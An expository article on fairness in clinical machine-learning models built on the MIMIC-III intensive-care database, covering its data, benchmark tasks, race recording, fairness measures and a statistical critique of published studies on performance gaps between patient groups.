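# Fairness and bias mitigation in clinical machine-learning models trained on the MIMIC-III intensive-care database

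## The MIMIC-III database, its prediction tasks and the measures of fairness

MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a public database of de-identified patient records from 2001 to 2012, collected in the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. Researchers use it to train clinical prediction models, which take in a patient's measurements and estimate, for example, the patient's chance of dying in hospital. Such a model can do well on average and still make more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. Fairness researchers measure these differences across protected attributes, which are demographic characteristics such as race, sex, age, language and insurance. In bias mitigation, they try to reduce the differences by changing the training data, the training procedure or the model's representation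 of the patient (the vector of numbers it computes from a record before making a prediction).

A blood-pressure reading depends on the patient's body, but whether and how often a nurse took one also depends on how the hospital treated the patient. A model trained on the hospital's records therefore learns from both the patient's body and the hospital's treatment.

### What the database holds

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 53,423 intensive-care stays by 38,597 patients aged 16 or over, plus 7,870 newborns. The adults had a median age of 65.8 years, 55.9% were male, and 11.5% of their hospital admissions ended in death. The median intensive-care stay was 2.1 days.

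Most of the data were recorded at the bedside. Nurses verified vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure about once an hour, and an average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results. The database also contains medication records, progress notes, discharge summaries, written reports on scans, billing codes for diagnoses and procedures, and basic demographic details. Staff entered these data to care for patients and bill for that care, and Johnson and colleagues deliberately left them close to their raw form.

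De-identification altered the dates and ages in MIMIC-III, and both changes matter for fairness work. The database's makers shifted each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200, which preserves the intervals within a record but makes it hard to see how care changed over the decade. They also obscured the birth dates of patients over 89, who appear with ages above 300, so anyone who compares age groups has to handle those patients separately.

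MIMIC-IV is a separate database from the same hospital. Its third version covers 2008 to 2022 and holds 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people, along with patients whom the hospital saw only in its emergency department (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The free-text notes are released separately. Since the two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012, the same person can appear in both, so a test on MIMIC-IV may not be an independent check on a model trained on MIMIC-III. MIMIC-III takes deaths after discharge from a federal Social Security file, whereas MIMIC-IV uses Massachusetts state records because Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, doubted the federal file's quality.

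MIMIC-III records private insurance separately from Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Before version 3.0, MIMIC-IV had only Medicare, Medicaid and "Other", which included private insurance. Studies using those versions therefore could not compare Medicaid patients with privately insured ones.

The eICU database is independent of both MIMIC databases. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, drew 200,859 stays in 2014 and 2015 from 208 US hospitals that used a remote-monitoring service run by Philips. The Boston hospital does not take part in that service. De-identification removed the free-text notes, so studies of clinical language cannot use eICU. However, researchers can use eICU to test models across many hospitals, whereas both MIMIC databases are limited to a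 single teaching hospital. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, argues that MIMIC-IV suits only a limited set of purposes and that researchers use it for others because they lack comparable data. The same concern applies to MIMIC-III, which comes from the same hospital.

### The benchmark tasks

For some years each research group cut its own set of patients from the MIMIC data and defined its own outcome, which made results hard to compare. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, published code that builds the same datasets for anyone with access to MIMIC-III. It defines four tasks:

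- In-hospital mortality: predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient will die before leaving hospital.
- Decompensation: predict at every hour, from the fourth onward, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours.
- Length of stay: predict at every hour how much longer the stay will last.
- Phenotyping: decide from the whole stay which of 25 conditions, such as sepsis or kidney failure, the patient had.

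The mortality labels are more reliable than the phenotype labels, which come from billing codes. A patient counts as having a condition only if someone diagnosed and coded it, so if doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the label for that group is wrong more often too.

The models use 17 variables: systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, temperature, blood glucose, blood pH, capillary refill rate, height, weight, and four scores from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness. For the neural networks, the code sorts the measurements into one-hour intervals and keeps the last value in each. If an hour has no measurement, the code carries the previous value forward, or fills in a standard "normal" value if there is no previous one. The networks also receive a marker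 for each variable and hour that shows whether the value was measured or filled in, so they can learn from which variables were measured and when, as well as from the values.

Missing values are often filled in for some variables. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) rebuilt the mortality dataset and found that 98% of stays had no capillary refill measurement, 81% had no height and about 70% had no oxygen fraction. Barely 1% had no heart rate measurement.

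Most fairness research on the benchmark concerns the mortality task, which covers a selected group of patients. Harutyunyan and colleagues started with more than 60,000 stays and dropped every hospital admission with more than one intensive-care stay or a transfer between units, and every patient under 18. This left 42,276 stays. For the mortality task they also dropped stays shorter than 48 hours, which halved the number to 21,139, with 2,797 deaths (13.23%). This excludes patients who died or recovered enough to leave within two days, so fairness findings on this task apply only to patients who were still in intensive care after 48 hours.

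The code sets aside 15% of patients for testing, which leaves 17,903 stays for training and 3,236 for testing on the mortality task. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that most differences between their models on this task were not statistically significant, which they attributed to the size of the test set. Comparing groups of patients divides the test set into even smaller samples.

### Who the patients are

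Röösli and colleagues found the benchmark's mortality model less accurate for Black patients and for patients on Medicaid. They also published a breakdown of the MIMIC-III mortality cohort by sex, age, race and insurance. Their table gives a total of 21,339 stays, but the counts for each characteristic add up to 21,139, which matches the benchmark's figure.

| Group | Stays | Share of stays | Died in hospital |
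|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15,043 | 71.2% | 12.9% |
| Black | 2,016 | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Hispanic | 679 | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Asian | 492 | 2.3% | 13.8% |
| "Other" race | 2,909 | 13.8% | 18.7% |
| Female | 9,510 | 45.0% | 13.5% |
| Male | 11,629 | 55.0% | 13.0% |
| Medicare | 12,286 | 58.1% | 15.3% |
| Private insurance | 6,326 | 29.9% | 10.2% |
| Medicaid | 1,813 | 8.6% | 10.3% |
| Other insurance | 714 | 3.4% | 11.6% |

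These raw death rates do not measure the effects of race or insurance. Medicare patients die more often largely because they are older. In the same cohort, the death rate rises from 5.6% among patients aged 18 to 29 to 21.8% among those aged 90 or more. The lower rate among Black patients could be due to their ages, the illnesses they were admitted with or the point at which doctors sent them to intensive care, and the table doesn't separate these explanations. Data for the smaller groups are also sparse, as the rates imply only about 55 deaths among Hispanic patients and 68 among Asian patients in the entire cohort.

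### How the hospital recorded race

According to MIMIC's documentation, race or ethnicity, insurance, language and religion come from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer records. The MIMIC field list defines ethnicity as what the patient stated, and the value is fixed within one admission. In MIMIC-IV, the value may differ between a patient's admissions, according to the page on the *admissions table*.

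The raw labels are much messier than five groups. Brown University's *dataset demographics* page lists those in MIMIC-IV, which include "White - Russian", "Black/Cape Verdean" and "Hispanic/Latino - Puerto Rican" as well as "Asian" and plain "Hispanic or Latino". A single field combines race, ethnicity and national origin. It also includes "unable to obtain" (2,468 records) and "patient declined to answer" (998), which don't describe any group. According to MIMIC, the permitted values changed between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, so code that groups patients in one database needs checking before anyone runs it on the other.

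Every study has to combine such labels into broader groups and choose the rules for doing so. Röösli and colleagues counted patients as White only if they were not Hispanic, counted Asian and Black patients as such whether or not they were Hispanic, and put the remaining Hispanic patients in a separate group. Everyone else went into "Other", including small populations such as American Indians and Pacific Islanders. Because the five groups together cover every patient, "Other" must also include those whose race the hospital never recorded.

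Patients whose race or ethnicity was not recorded probably make up most of the "Other" group, which is 15.2% of the benchmark's mortality cohort. Edhi, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Unknown Race/Ethnicity on Mortality*, found that race or ethnicity was unknown for 12.56% of 38,578 adult patients in MIMIC-III. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the study and the benchmark selected patients differently.

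The same study is relevant to the 18.7% death rate. Over 90 days, patients of unknown race died at 1.20 times the rate of patients whose race was on record, and at 1.38 times that rate after adjustment for other variables. A plausible reason is that the sickest patients arrive unconscious or on a ventilator, so staff cannot ask them their race. Edhi and colleagues did not test this, and the gap widened after adjustment, which suggests that there may be other reasons. They also trained a mortality model that ranked patients reasonably well in both groups (AUROC above 0.8) but raised significantly more false alarms among patients of unknown race.

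Because its death rate is high, "Other" makes up 13.8% of stays but about 19% of deaths. A researcher who drops the category therefore loses nearly a fifth of the deaths that the model is supposed to predict. Keeping it as a comparison group is not much better, since a result for "Other" describes no actual population. The missing entries may also distort the figures for the named groups. If one in ten of the "Other" stays belonged to Black patients, and those patients died at the category's average rate, the death rate for Black patients would rise from 9.2% to 10.4%. Adding the same number of stays to the White group would raise its rate only from 12.9% to 13.0%.

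Recovering missing race entries from the notes has had modest success. Edhi and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to read the discharge notes of patients whose race was unknown. It assigned a race to 10% of them, with nearly 80% accuracy. For further work of this kind, PhysioNet's *Contextualized Race and Ethnicity Annotations for Clinical Text* provides 17,281 hand-labelled sentences from the notes of 12,000 intensive-care patients at the same hospital between 2001 and 2012.

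### Measures of accuracy and fairness

To define the fairness measures, let Y = 1 if the patient died and Y = 0 if not, and let S be the model's predicted risk of death, between 0 and 1. The model flags a patient (F = 1) when S reaches a threshold that the user picks. A is the patient's group, and P(X | Z) is the probability of X among patients for whom Z holds.

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one patient at random from those who died, with predicted risk S₁, and one from those who survived, with predicted risk S₀. Then

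AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. No threshold enters into it, which is convenient, but a hospital that acts on alerts has to set one. What then matters is recall, also known as the true-positive rate, together with the false-positive rate:

recall in group a = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

false-positive rate in group a = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A = a).

The recall gap is the difference in recall between two groups. Recall can be poor even when the AUROC is high. When Röösli and colleagues re-ran the benchmark's mortality model on MIMIC-III, it reached an AUROC of 0.861, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged only about a quarter of the patients who died. Its overall accuracy was still 89.6%, but a model that flagged no one would have scored 88.4%, the share of test patients who survived.

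Calibration concerns the risk figure itself. A model is calibrated in every group if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every risk level s and every group a.

If a model is calibrated for every group, 10% of the patients in each group who are given a 10% risk of death will die. A weaker check, calibration-in-the-large, compares only a group's average predicted risk with its death rate, so overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others.

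Two further criteria apply to the flags. Demographic parity asks for the same share of flags in every group:

P(F = 1 | A = a) = P(F = 1 | A = b).

Equalized odds asks for the same recall and the same false-positive rate:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Under a simpler definition, a model is fair if its inputs exclude the protected attribute. The benchmark's mortality model meets this definition, but Röösli and colleagues found that it performed unequally.

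When death rates differ between groups, even a good model generally cannot satisfy all of these criteria together. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 stays illustrates this. The model gives every patient a risk of either 40% or 5% and flags those at 40%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40% risk (flagged) | 200, of whom 80 die | 400, of whom 160 die |
| Stays at 5% risk (not flagged) | 800, of whom 40 die | 600, of whom 30 die |
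| Death rate | 12% | 19% |
| Calibrated? | yes | yes |
| Share flagged | 20% | 40% |
| Recall | 80/120 = 67% | 160/190 = 84% |
| False-positive rate | 120/880 = 14% | 240/810 = 30% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a patient with a predicted risk of 40% has a 40% chance of dying, and the AUROC is nearly the same. But the model violates demographic parity, since it flags twice as many patients in group 2, and equalized odds, since it misses a third of the deaths in group 1 and only a sixth in group 2. These differences arise because group 2 has more high-risk patients, so a larger share of its deaths falls above the threshold, and not because the risk estimates are wrong.

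To equalize recall by raising it to 84% in group 1, the hospital would also have to flag about 420 of that group's low-risk patients, about 400 of whom would survive. This would raise the group's false-positive rate from 14% to 59%.

The conflict also runs in the other direction. Write p for a group's death rate. The chance that a flagged patient dies is

P(Y = 1 | F = 1) = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)).

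Suppose that a different model satisfies equalized odds, with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate in both groups. If the death rate p is 12% in one group and 19% in the other, a flagged patient has a 52% chance of dying in the first group and a 65% chance in the second. A doctor who assumes the same risk for every flagged patient will be wrong about at least one group. When a model satisfies equalized odds and detects some deaths, flagged patients in both groups have the same risk only if the groups have equal death rates or the model raises no false alarms.

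Demographic parity is the most disputed of these criteria in medicine, because it takes no account of who is ill. In the MIMIC-III mortality cohort, a perfect model would violate demographic parity, because it would flag exactly the patients who go on to die, who make up 5.6% of the youngest age group and 21.8% of the oldest. Suppose the model instead had to flag 13.2% of every age group, the overall death rate. Of the 873 stays of patients under 30, about 49 ended in death, but the model would have to flag about 115, so at least 66 would be false alarms. Of the 1,109 stays of patients aged 90 or more, about 242 ended in death, but the model could flag only about 147, so it would miss at least 95 deaths even if every flag were right.

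Demographic parity can still be justified when the recorded outcome is itself a product of unequal treatment, because recall, false-positive rates and calibration all treat that outcome as the truth. Röösli and colleagues point to studies in which non-White patients with acute pain were less likely to receive painkillers. A model trained to predict who gets a painkiller would learn that pattern, and because the records contain it too, the model could satisfy equalized odds while recommending painkillers less often for the same patients. Requiring equal flag rates would at least expose the disparity. However, this argument applies only if there is reason to believe that the groups are in equal need. That may be reasonable for acute pain, but it is plainly not for the risk of death at 25 and at 90. For race in MIMIC-III, the raw death rates cannot show whether need is equal, because the hospital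 never recorded race for roughly one patient in eight.

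## Differences in accuracy between patient groups in models of vital signs and laboratory values

Röösli and colleagues found that the MIMIC-III benchmark's mortality model performed unequally across patient groups, even though it receives no demographic information. Models that use clinical notes also perform unequally, but notes, unlike measurements such as heart rate, can explicitly include the patient's race.

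Such gaps can also arise by chance, which is a serious concern with MIMIC-III because several reported differences depend on a few dozen deaths or fewer.

### The benchmark model in Boston and at Stanford

Röösli and colleagues chose the best of the benchmark's single-task models, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the measurements hour by hour and updates a running summary. They trained and tested it on MIMIC-III, as the benchmark does, and then applied it unchanged to 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford from 2014 to 2019. They also trained a new copy on Stanford data and tested it on other Stanford patients. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals from randomly resampling the test set 10,000 times.

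| Model and test data | Death rate in the test set | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on MIMIC-III | 11.6% | 0.861 (0.842–0.879) | 0.499 (0.452–0.546) | 25.5% (21.1–29.9) | 61.8% |
| Trained on MIMIC-III, tested at Stanford | 10.2% | 0.827 (0.810–0.843) | 0.408 (0.372–0.446) | 18.6% (15.6–21.6) | 65.8% |
| Trained and tested at Stanford | 10.2% | 0.872 (0.839–0.904) | 0.500 (0.403–0.601) | 18.4% (11.2–26.5) | 78.3% |

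Precision is the share of flagged patients who die. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the death rate, so a value of 0.5 is well above chance here.

The AUROC on MIMIC-III almost exactly matches the benchmark's published 0.862. At Stanford, the Boston-trained model still ranked patients fairly well but underestimated their risk of death, predicting an average of 7.0% when 10.2% died. Training on Stanford's data restored the AUROC, but the new model still detected fewer than one in five deaths.

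The 0.5 threshold causes most of the missed deaths. Deaths are a small minority of the training data, so the model seldom predicts a risk above 50%, even for patients who go on to die. Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, trained an LSTM on the same MIMIC-III task but recalibrated its risks and chose the threshold that worked best on separate validation patients. Before any bias correction, their model detected 61% of deaths, and 40% of the patients it flagged died. Its AUROC was 0.86, the same as in the audit, so the two models rank patients about equally well. Recall for any group is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

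### The argument from death rates

Röösli and colleagues found that a model tested on MIMIC-III had a lower AUROC and AUPRC for Medicaid patients than for privately insured patients, and for Black patients than for White patients. Its performance did not differ notably between women and men.

They expected a model to do worse in groups with more deaths, so they counted a performance gap as evidence of unfairness only if the two groups had similar death rates or if the group with the higher death rate got better predictions. The Medicaid gap qualified because death rates in the test set were nearly equal, at 8.5% for Medicaid and 8.3% for private insurance. The racial gap qualified because the model ranked White patients more accurately than Black patients, even though White patients had the higher death rate (11.3% versus 9.7%). By the same rule, they set aside the model's good results for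 Hispanic patients, whose death rate was only 7.3%.

This argument is stronger for insurance than for race, because a higher death rate tends to raise AUPRC. If a model had 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate in both racial groups, as in the earlier example, 46% of flagged Black patients would die, compared with 50% of flagged White patients. White patients' higher death rate therefore explains part of their higher AUPRC, so the evidence for a racial gap has to come from AUROC.

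AUROC does not inherently depend on the death rate in this way, because it compares one patient who died with one who survived, however many there are of each. But groups with more deaths tend to have lower AUROCs in practice. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) trained five neural networks to predict in-hospital death from the first 24 hours of a stay. They used 43,005 stays from MIMIC-IV, not MIMIC-III, and included demographic details in the inputs. Across groups defined by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance, the correlation between a group's death rate and its AUROC was −0.92.

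The gaps were modest. The largest within any attribute was 0.08, or 0.11 among patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer, and differences between ethnic groups were small. The clearest pattern was that all five networks were more accurate for patients under 55 than for older ones. Meng and colleagues put Medicaid and Medicare patients into one group, so their results cannot confirm or refute the Medicaid gap.

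Age may explain the correlation, since older patients die more often and also seem harder to rank. If so, the racial gap in the benchmark model is more surprising, because the model ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients even though Black patients in MIMIC-III tend to be younger. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives a median age of 58 for Black patients and 64 for White patients in the database.

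### How many deaths each gap depends on

Recall is a proportion of deaths, so its precision depends on how many patients in the group died and not on how many the hospital treated. For a measured recall r and n deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

The number of deaths in each racial group of the benchmark's test set can be inferred from two studies. *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, by Karim, Pias and colleagues, uses a MIMIC-III test set of the same size, and its percentages fit 290 Black, 110 Hispanic and 63 Asian patients. If 28 of the 290 Black and 8 of the 110 Hispanic patients died, the death rates are 9.7% and 7.3%, matching those Röösli and colleagues report. The other rows in the table assume that each group makes up the same share of the test set as of the whole cohort.

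| Group in the benchmark test set | Stays | Deaths | Margin on a recall of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3,236 | 374 | ±4 points |
| White | about 2,300 | about 260 | ±5 points |
| Black | about 290 | about 28 | ±16 points |
| Hispanic | about 110 | about 8 | ±30 points |
| Private insurance | about 970 | about 80 | ±9 points |
| Medicaid | about 280 | about 24 | ±17 points |

The formula is only approximate for a group with eight deaths, but for all patients combined it gives the same margin as the resampling by Röösli and colleagues.

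A measured recall of 25% for Black patients means that the model detects 7 of the 28 deaths, and it is compatible with a true recall of about 9% to 41%. The difference from White patients would be statistically clear only if the model detected about 3 deaths or fewer. AUROC also depends on the survivors, but the small number of deaths still limits its precision. By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.86 has a margin of error of about 0.09 for Black patients and 0.10 for Medicaid patients.

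By this calculation, the recall gaps that Afrose and colleagues found before correction could be due to chance. Their model detected 50% of deaths among Black patients, 61% among all patients and 83% among Hispanic patients. The figure for Black patients is based on 28 deaths, so its margin of error is about 19 percentage points, wide enough to include the overall 61%. The difference between Black and Hispanic patients amounts to about 14 deaths detected out of 28 against about 7 out of 8. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.10, before any adjustment for comparing the highest and lowest of four groups.

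Afrose and colleagues also report that only 9% of the patients under 30 whom their model flagged died, compared with 40% of all flagged patients. Much of this gap comes from the low death rate among young patients, which was 5.6% in the cohort. At that death rate, if the model had the same recall and false-positive rate for this group as it had overall, about 23% of the flagged patients would have died. The remaining difference, between 23% and 9%, depends on roughly seven deaths.

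Röösli and colleagues also tested the Boston-trained model on different patients, at Stanford, which helps to judge the gaps in their audit. Predictions were again much worse for Black patients than for White patients, although the two groups had similar death rates (9.3% and 8.7%). Only about 33 of the 354 Stanford stays by Black patients ended in death, but a gap in the same direction in two separate sets of patients is harder to attribute to chance. The gap was even wider after retraining, but this adds almost no evidence. The retrained model's scores are consistent with a test set of about 960 stays, in which a 7.3% death rate among Black patients means about four deaths.

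The evidence for a Medicaid gap is weaker. The gap appeared on MIMIC-III, with about 24 deaths among Medicaid patients, and again in the small Stanford test set after retraining. But Röösli and colleagues also ran the Boston-trained model on all of Stanford's patients. This test had by far the most data, including about 100 deaths among Medicaid patients, and it showed no meaningful difference between insurance groups. Medicaid patients in Massachusetts and California may differ, so the Stanford result does not rule out a gap in Boston.

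Röösli and colleagues describe both gaps as significant. This seems plausible but not settled for the ranking of Black patients, and the evidence is weak for Medicaid patients. Their finding of no notable sex difference on MIMIC-III is better supported, because the test set includes more than 150 deaths among each sex and a large gap would probably have shown up.

### Predicted risk and observed deaths

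A model can rank the patients in a group well by risk and still overestimate or underestimate the risk for all of them. On MIMIC-III, the benchmark model predicted an average risk of death of 10.4%, but 11.6% of patients died. Its estimates were closest for privately insured patients, too low for Medicare patients and slightly too high for Medicaid patients. It also overestimated risk for Hispanic patients, although the intervals for all the smaller ethnic groups were wide.

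The Medicare result is the most reliable of these, because Medicare patients account for more than half of the stays and Röösli and colleagues found that the model also underestimated their risk at Stanford. The likely cause is that the model does not receive patients' ages, so it assigns the same risk to an 85-year-old and a 40-year-old with identical measurements.

Röösli and colleagues also compared predicted risk with the Charlson index, a weighted score of chronic illnesses. They could calculate it only for Stanford patients, since MIMIC-III lacks full medical histories. At the same level of predicted risk, Medicare patients scored about one point higher on the index than other patients. They warn that older patients might not get the resources they need if a hospital used the model to allocate care.

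Sarkar and colleagues tested calibration on far more patients. They studied severity scores, fixed formulas that hospitals use to summarise how ill a patient is. On MIMIC-III they used the Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score (OASIS), which predicts the risk of death from ten variables collected in the first 24 hours. Its developers derived it from 81,087 admissions to 86 US intensive-care units. The last column divides actual deaths by predicted deaths, so a value below 1 means that the score overestimated mortality.

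| Group in MIMIC-III | Stays | Deaths | AUROC | Predicted death rate | Observed death rate | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 35,997 | 4,114 | 0.76 | 14.1% | 11.4% | 0.81 |
| Black | 4,853 | 443 | 0.75 | 13.5% | 9.1% | 0.68 |
| Hispanic | 1,784 | 134 | 0.76 | 11.8% | 7.5% | 0.64 |
| Asian | 1,189 | 156 | 0.77 | 13.9% | 13.1% | 0.95 |

OASIS ranked patients equally well in all four groups (p = 0.85), but it overestimated mortality in all of them, most for Black and Hispanic patients. This gap is much too large to be explained by small samples. The mortality ratio for Black patients, based on 443 deaths, has a margin of error of about 0.06, and the margin for White patients is less than half that.

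The difference between Black and White patients also appeared in eICU, where Sarkar and colleagues used APACHE IVa, a more detailed score with 142 variables. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.67 for Black patients, based on 1,219 deaths, and 0.76 for White patients. For Hispanic patients it was 0.73, which was much closer to the ratio for White patients than in MIMIC-III. AUROCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.89 and were highest for Hispanic patients.

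Sarkar and colleagues could not say why the scores erred more for Black and Hispanic patients. Improvements in medicine since the scores were developed could explain why the scores overestimate mortality, but should have affected every group. The researchers doubted that Black and Hispanic patients had received better care than others. They suggested that a long-standing abnormality, such as raised creatinine from chronic kidney disease, may make a patient look more acutely ill than they are. They also noted that the two groups were younger and may have had less chronic disease, although OASIS already adjusts for age.

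The study excluded patients of unknown race, who die more often in MIMIC-III. Excluding them could distort the comparison if the hospital failed to record race more often for Black patients who died than for White patients who died. Sarkar and colleagues considered such a bias extremely unlikely but could not check for it.

The overestimates matter if doctors use a score to decide who gets treatment. Guidelines in New York and Michigan proposed rationing ventilators by another score, SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rates the function of six organ systems. Among MIMIC-III patients with a SOFA score of 7 or less, 5.6% of Black patients and 7.9% of White patients died. At scores from 8 to 11, where the guidelines call for reviewing whether to continue treatment, the rates were 24.4% and 28.5%. Above 11, they were almost the same. A doctor who assumed that patients with the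 same score in the middle range had the same risk of death would have somewhat overestimated the risk for Black patients.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

Röösli and colleagues found that the benchmark model ranked Black patients by risk less accurately than White patients, whereas Sarkar and colleagues found that OASIS ranked both groups equally well but overestimated Black patients' risk. These findings conflict less when ranking and calibration are considered separately, because equal AUROCs are not evidence of equal calibration. For example, multiplying every Black patient's predicted risk by 1.5 in a calibrated score would leave their order and AUROC unchanged, but the score would then predict 50% too many deaths among them.

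The two studies still differ on whether Black patients are harder to rank by risk, but they tested different models on different patients. OASIS uses one day of data, includes age and whether the admission was an emergency, and covers both short and long stays. The benchmark model uses 48 hours of data, does not include age, and applies only to patients still in intensive care after two days. Its overall AUROC is also higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.76. As a neural network, the benchmark model might gain that accuracy by learning patterns that hold best for the White majority, which OASIS, a ten-variable formula, is less able to do. Neither study tested this.

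The difference could also be due to chance, since the AUROC for Black patients has a margin of error of about 0.03 in Sarkar and colleagues' study and 0.09 in the MIMIC-III part of the audit. Running OASIS on the benchmark's own test patients would help show whether the model, the choice of patients or chance explains the difference.

Calibration results do not carry over from one model to another either. OASIS was developed on data from other hospitals, while the benchmark model was trained on MIMIC-III, and Röösli and colleagues did not find that the benchmark model greatly overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, as OASIS did. When they retrained the model on Stanford data, its average calibration was best for Black patients, but its ranking of patients by risk was by far the worst in that group. Both results are weak evidence because the group had only about four deaths.

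### Adding race and sex as inputs

Researchers disagree about whether a clinical model should receive demographic information. Karim and colleagues used a method they call DiffImp to test the effect of including it. They trained each model with no demographic inputs, with sex, with race and with both, and compared its predictions for the same patients. The models were an LSTM, a Transformer (a network that relates all the hours of a stay to one another) and BERT, a pretrained language model that received the measurements as text. The data came from the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark and a similar benchmark built from eICU.

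Overall performance barely changed when the models received race as an input, but the LSTM's recall for deaths among Asian patients in MIMIC-III fell from 0.79 to 0.46, a relative drop of 41.9%. The Transformer's recall for Hispanic patients fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

These drops involve very few people. The published figures for Asian patients are consistent with 13 deaths in the test set and three training runs for each setting. If so, the LSTM detected 31 of 39 deaths across the three runs without race and 18 of 39 with it, a difference of about four patients per run. The drop for Hispanic patients is two to three patients per run. Asian patients were also the only racial group whose recall did not fall when the Transformer received race, and its balanced accuracy for them (the average of recall for deaths and recall for survivors) rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Racial information could affect the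 two models differently, but opposite results based on 13 deaths look more like noise.

The comparison is also complicated because Karim and colleagues chose a new threshold for each version of a model, and the thresholds generally rose when they added demographic inputs. A higher threshold lowers recall even if the ranking of patients stays the same, and the LSTM's recall fell in every racial group. They acknowledge that the differences were not statistically significant and that some changes may reflect differences between training runs. Their experiment is not good evidence that adding race harms Asian patients or helps any patients.

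Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic bias in machine learning based delirium prediction*, compared accuracy between patient groups in models that predict delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in seriously ill patients. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and tested them on 11,940 MIMIC-III patients. The overall AUROC was 0.87 with or without demographic inputs. The spread in AUROC between racial groups was 0.01 without those inputs and 0.03 with them. The spreads by sex and by age were both 0.02 in either case.

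They then repeated the comparison on matched patients, pairing people from different groups who had similar values for the other variables. Matching should have narrowed the gaps if differences in illness had caused them, but it did not narrow the gap for race. The spread between racial groups stayed at 0.01 without demographic inputs and was 0.04 with them. At a second hospital, in St Louis, leaving race out of the model did not change the racial gap.

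Tripathi and colleagues mark gaps as small as 0.01 as statistically significant, based on a t-test across 150 random redraws of the test set. Redrawing the same patients adds no new information, so such a test can make a tiny gap look certain. The test set had only 106 Black and 27 Hispanic patients with delirium, so the margins of error on their AUROCs are roughly 0.04 and 0.09. None of the racial gaps is clearly larger than this uncertainty. The labels are also weak because they come from billing codes, like the benchmark's phenotype labels, and doctors often fail to diagnose delirium.

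### Readmission within 30 days

*Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database* (Raza, 2023) tests models that predict whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge. Raza selected 6,500 MIMIC-III cases, half of them readmissions, and trained several models on vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses, medication and demographic details. The best model was a small neural network. Raza counted a group as fairly treated if its error rate was between 80% and 125% of the rate in a reference group, such as men or White patients.

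| Group | Readmissions missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7% | 32% |
| Women | 12% | 22% |
| White | 12% | 35% |
| Black | 2% | 27% |
| Medicare | 8% | 37% |
| Medicaid | 6% | 19% |
| Private insurance | 14% | 25% |
| English speakers | 10% | 34% |
| Speakers of other languages | 7% | 16% |

By these figures, the model missed more readmissions among women than men, but fewer among Black patients than White patients and fewer among Medicaid patients than privately insured patients. The gaps by race and insurance were reversed in the mortality model. Raza writes that false-positive rates were higher for women, Black patients and people who do not speak English, but they are lower in the table.

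A more serious problem is that the audit's figures are inconsistent. The network's overall recall was 81%, so it missed 19% of readmissions, but the reported miss rates were only 7% for men and 12% for women. If half of the patients were readmitted, those miss rates also imply that the model flagged at least 44% of all patients, but Raza reports that it flagged 35% of men and 25% of women. The group figures may come from a different set of patients. Without confidence intervals or counts of readmissions in each group, they are not good evidence of a gap in either direction.

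### Larger samples

MIMIC-III has too few deaths in most minority groups to measure recall precisely. Estimating a recall of 25% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 deaths, but the benchmark's entire mortality cohort includes only about 185 among Black patients. Researchers could test on all 185 by using cross-validation, in which they train the model several times and hold out a different part of the data for testing each time, but the margin of error would still be about 6 points.

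Test sets drawn from MIMIC-IV can also include few deaths among Black patients. The one in *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) had 472 Black patients, of whom only 41 died. Sarkar and colleagues' eICU sample had 1,219 deaths among Black patients, which would reduce the margin of error to about 2 points.

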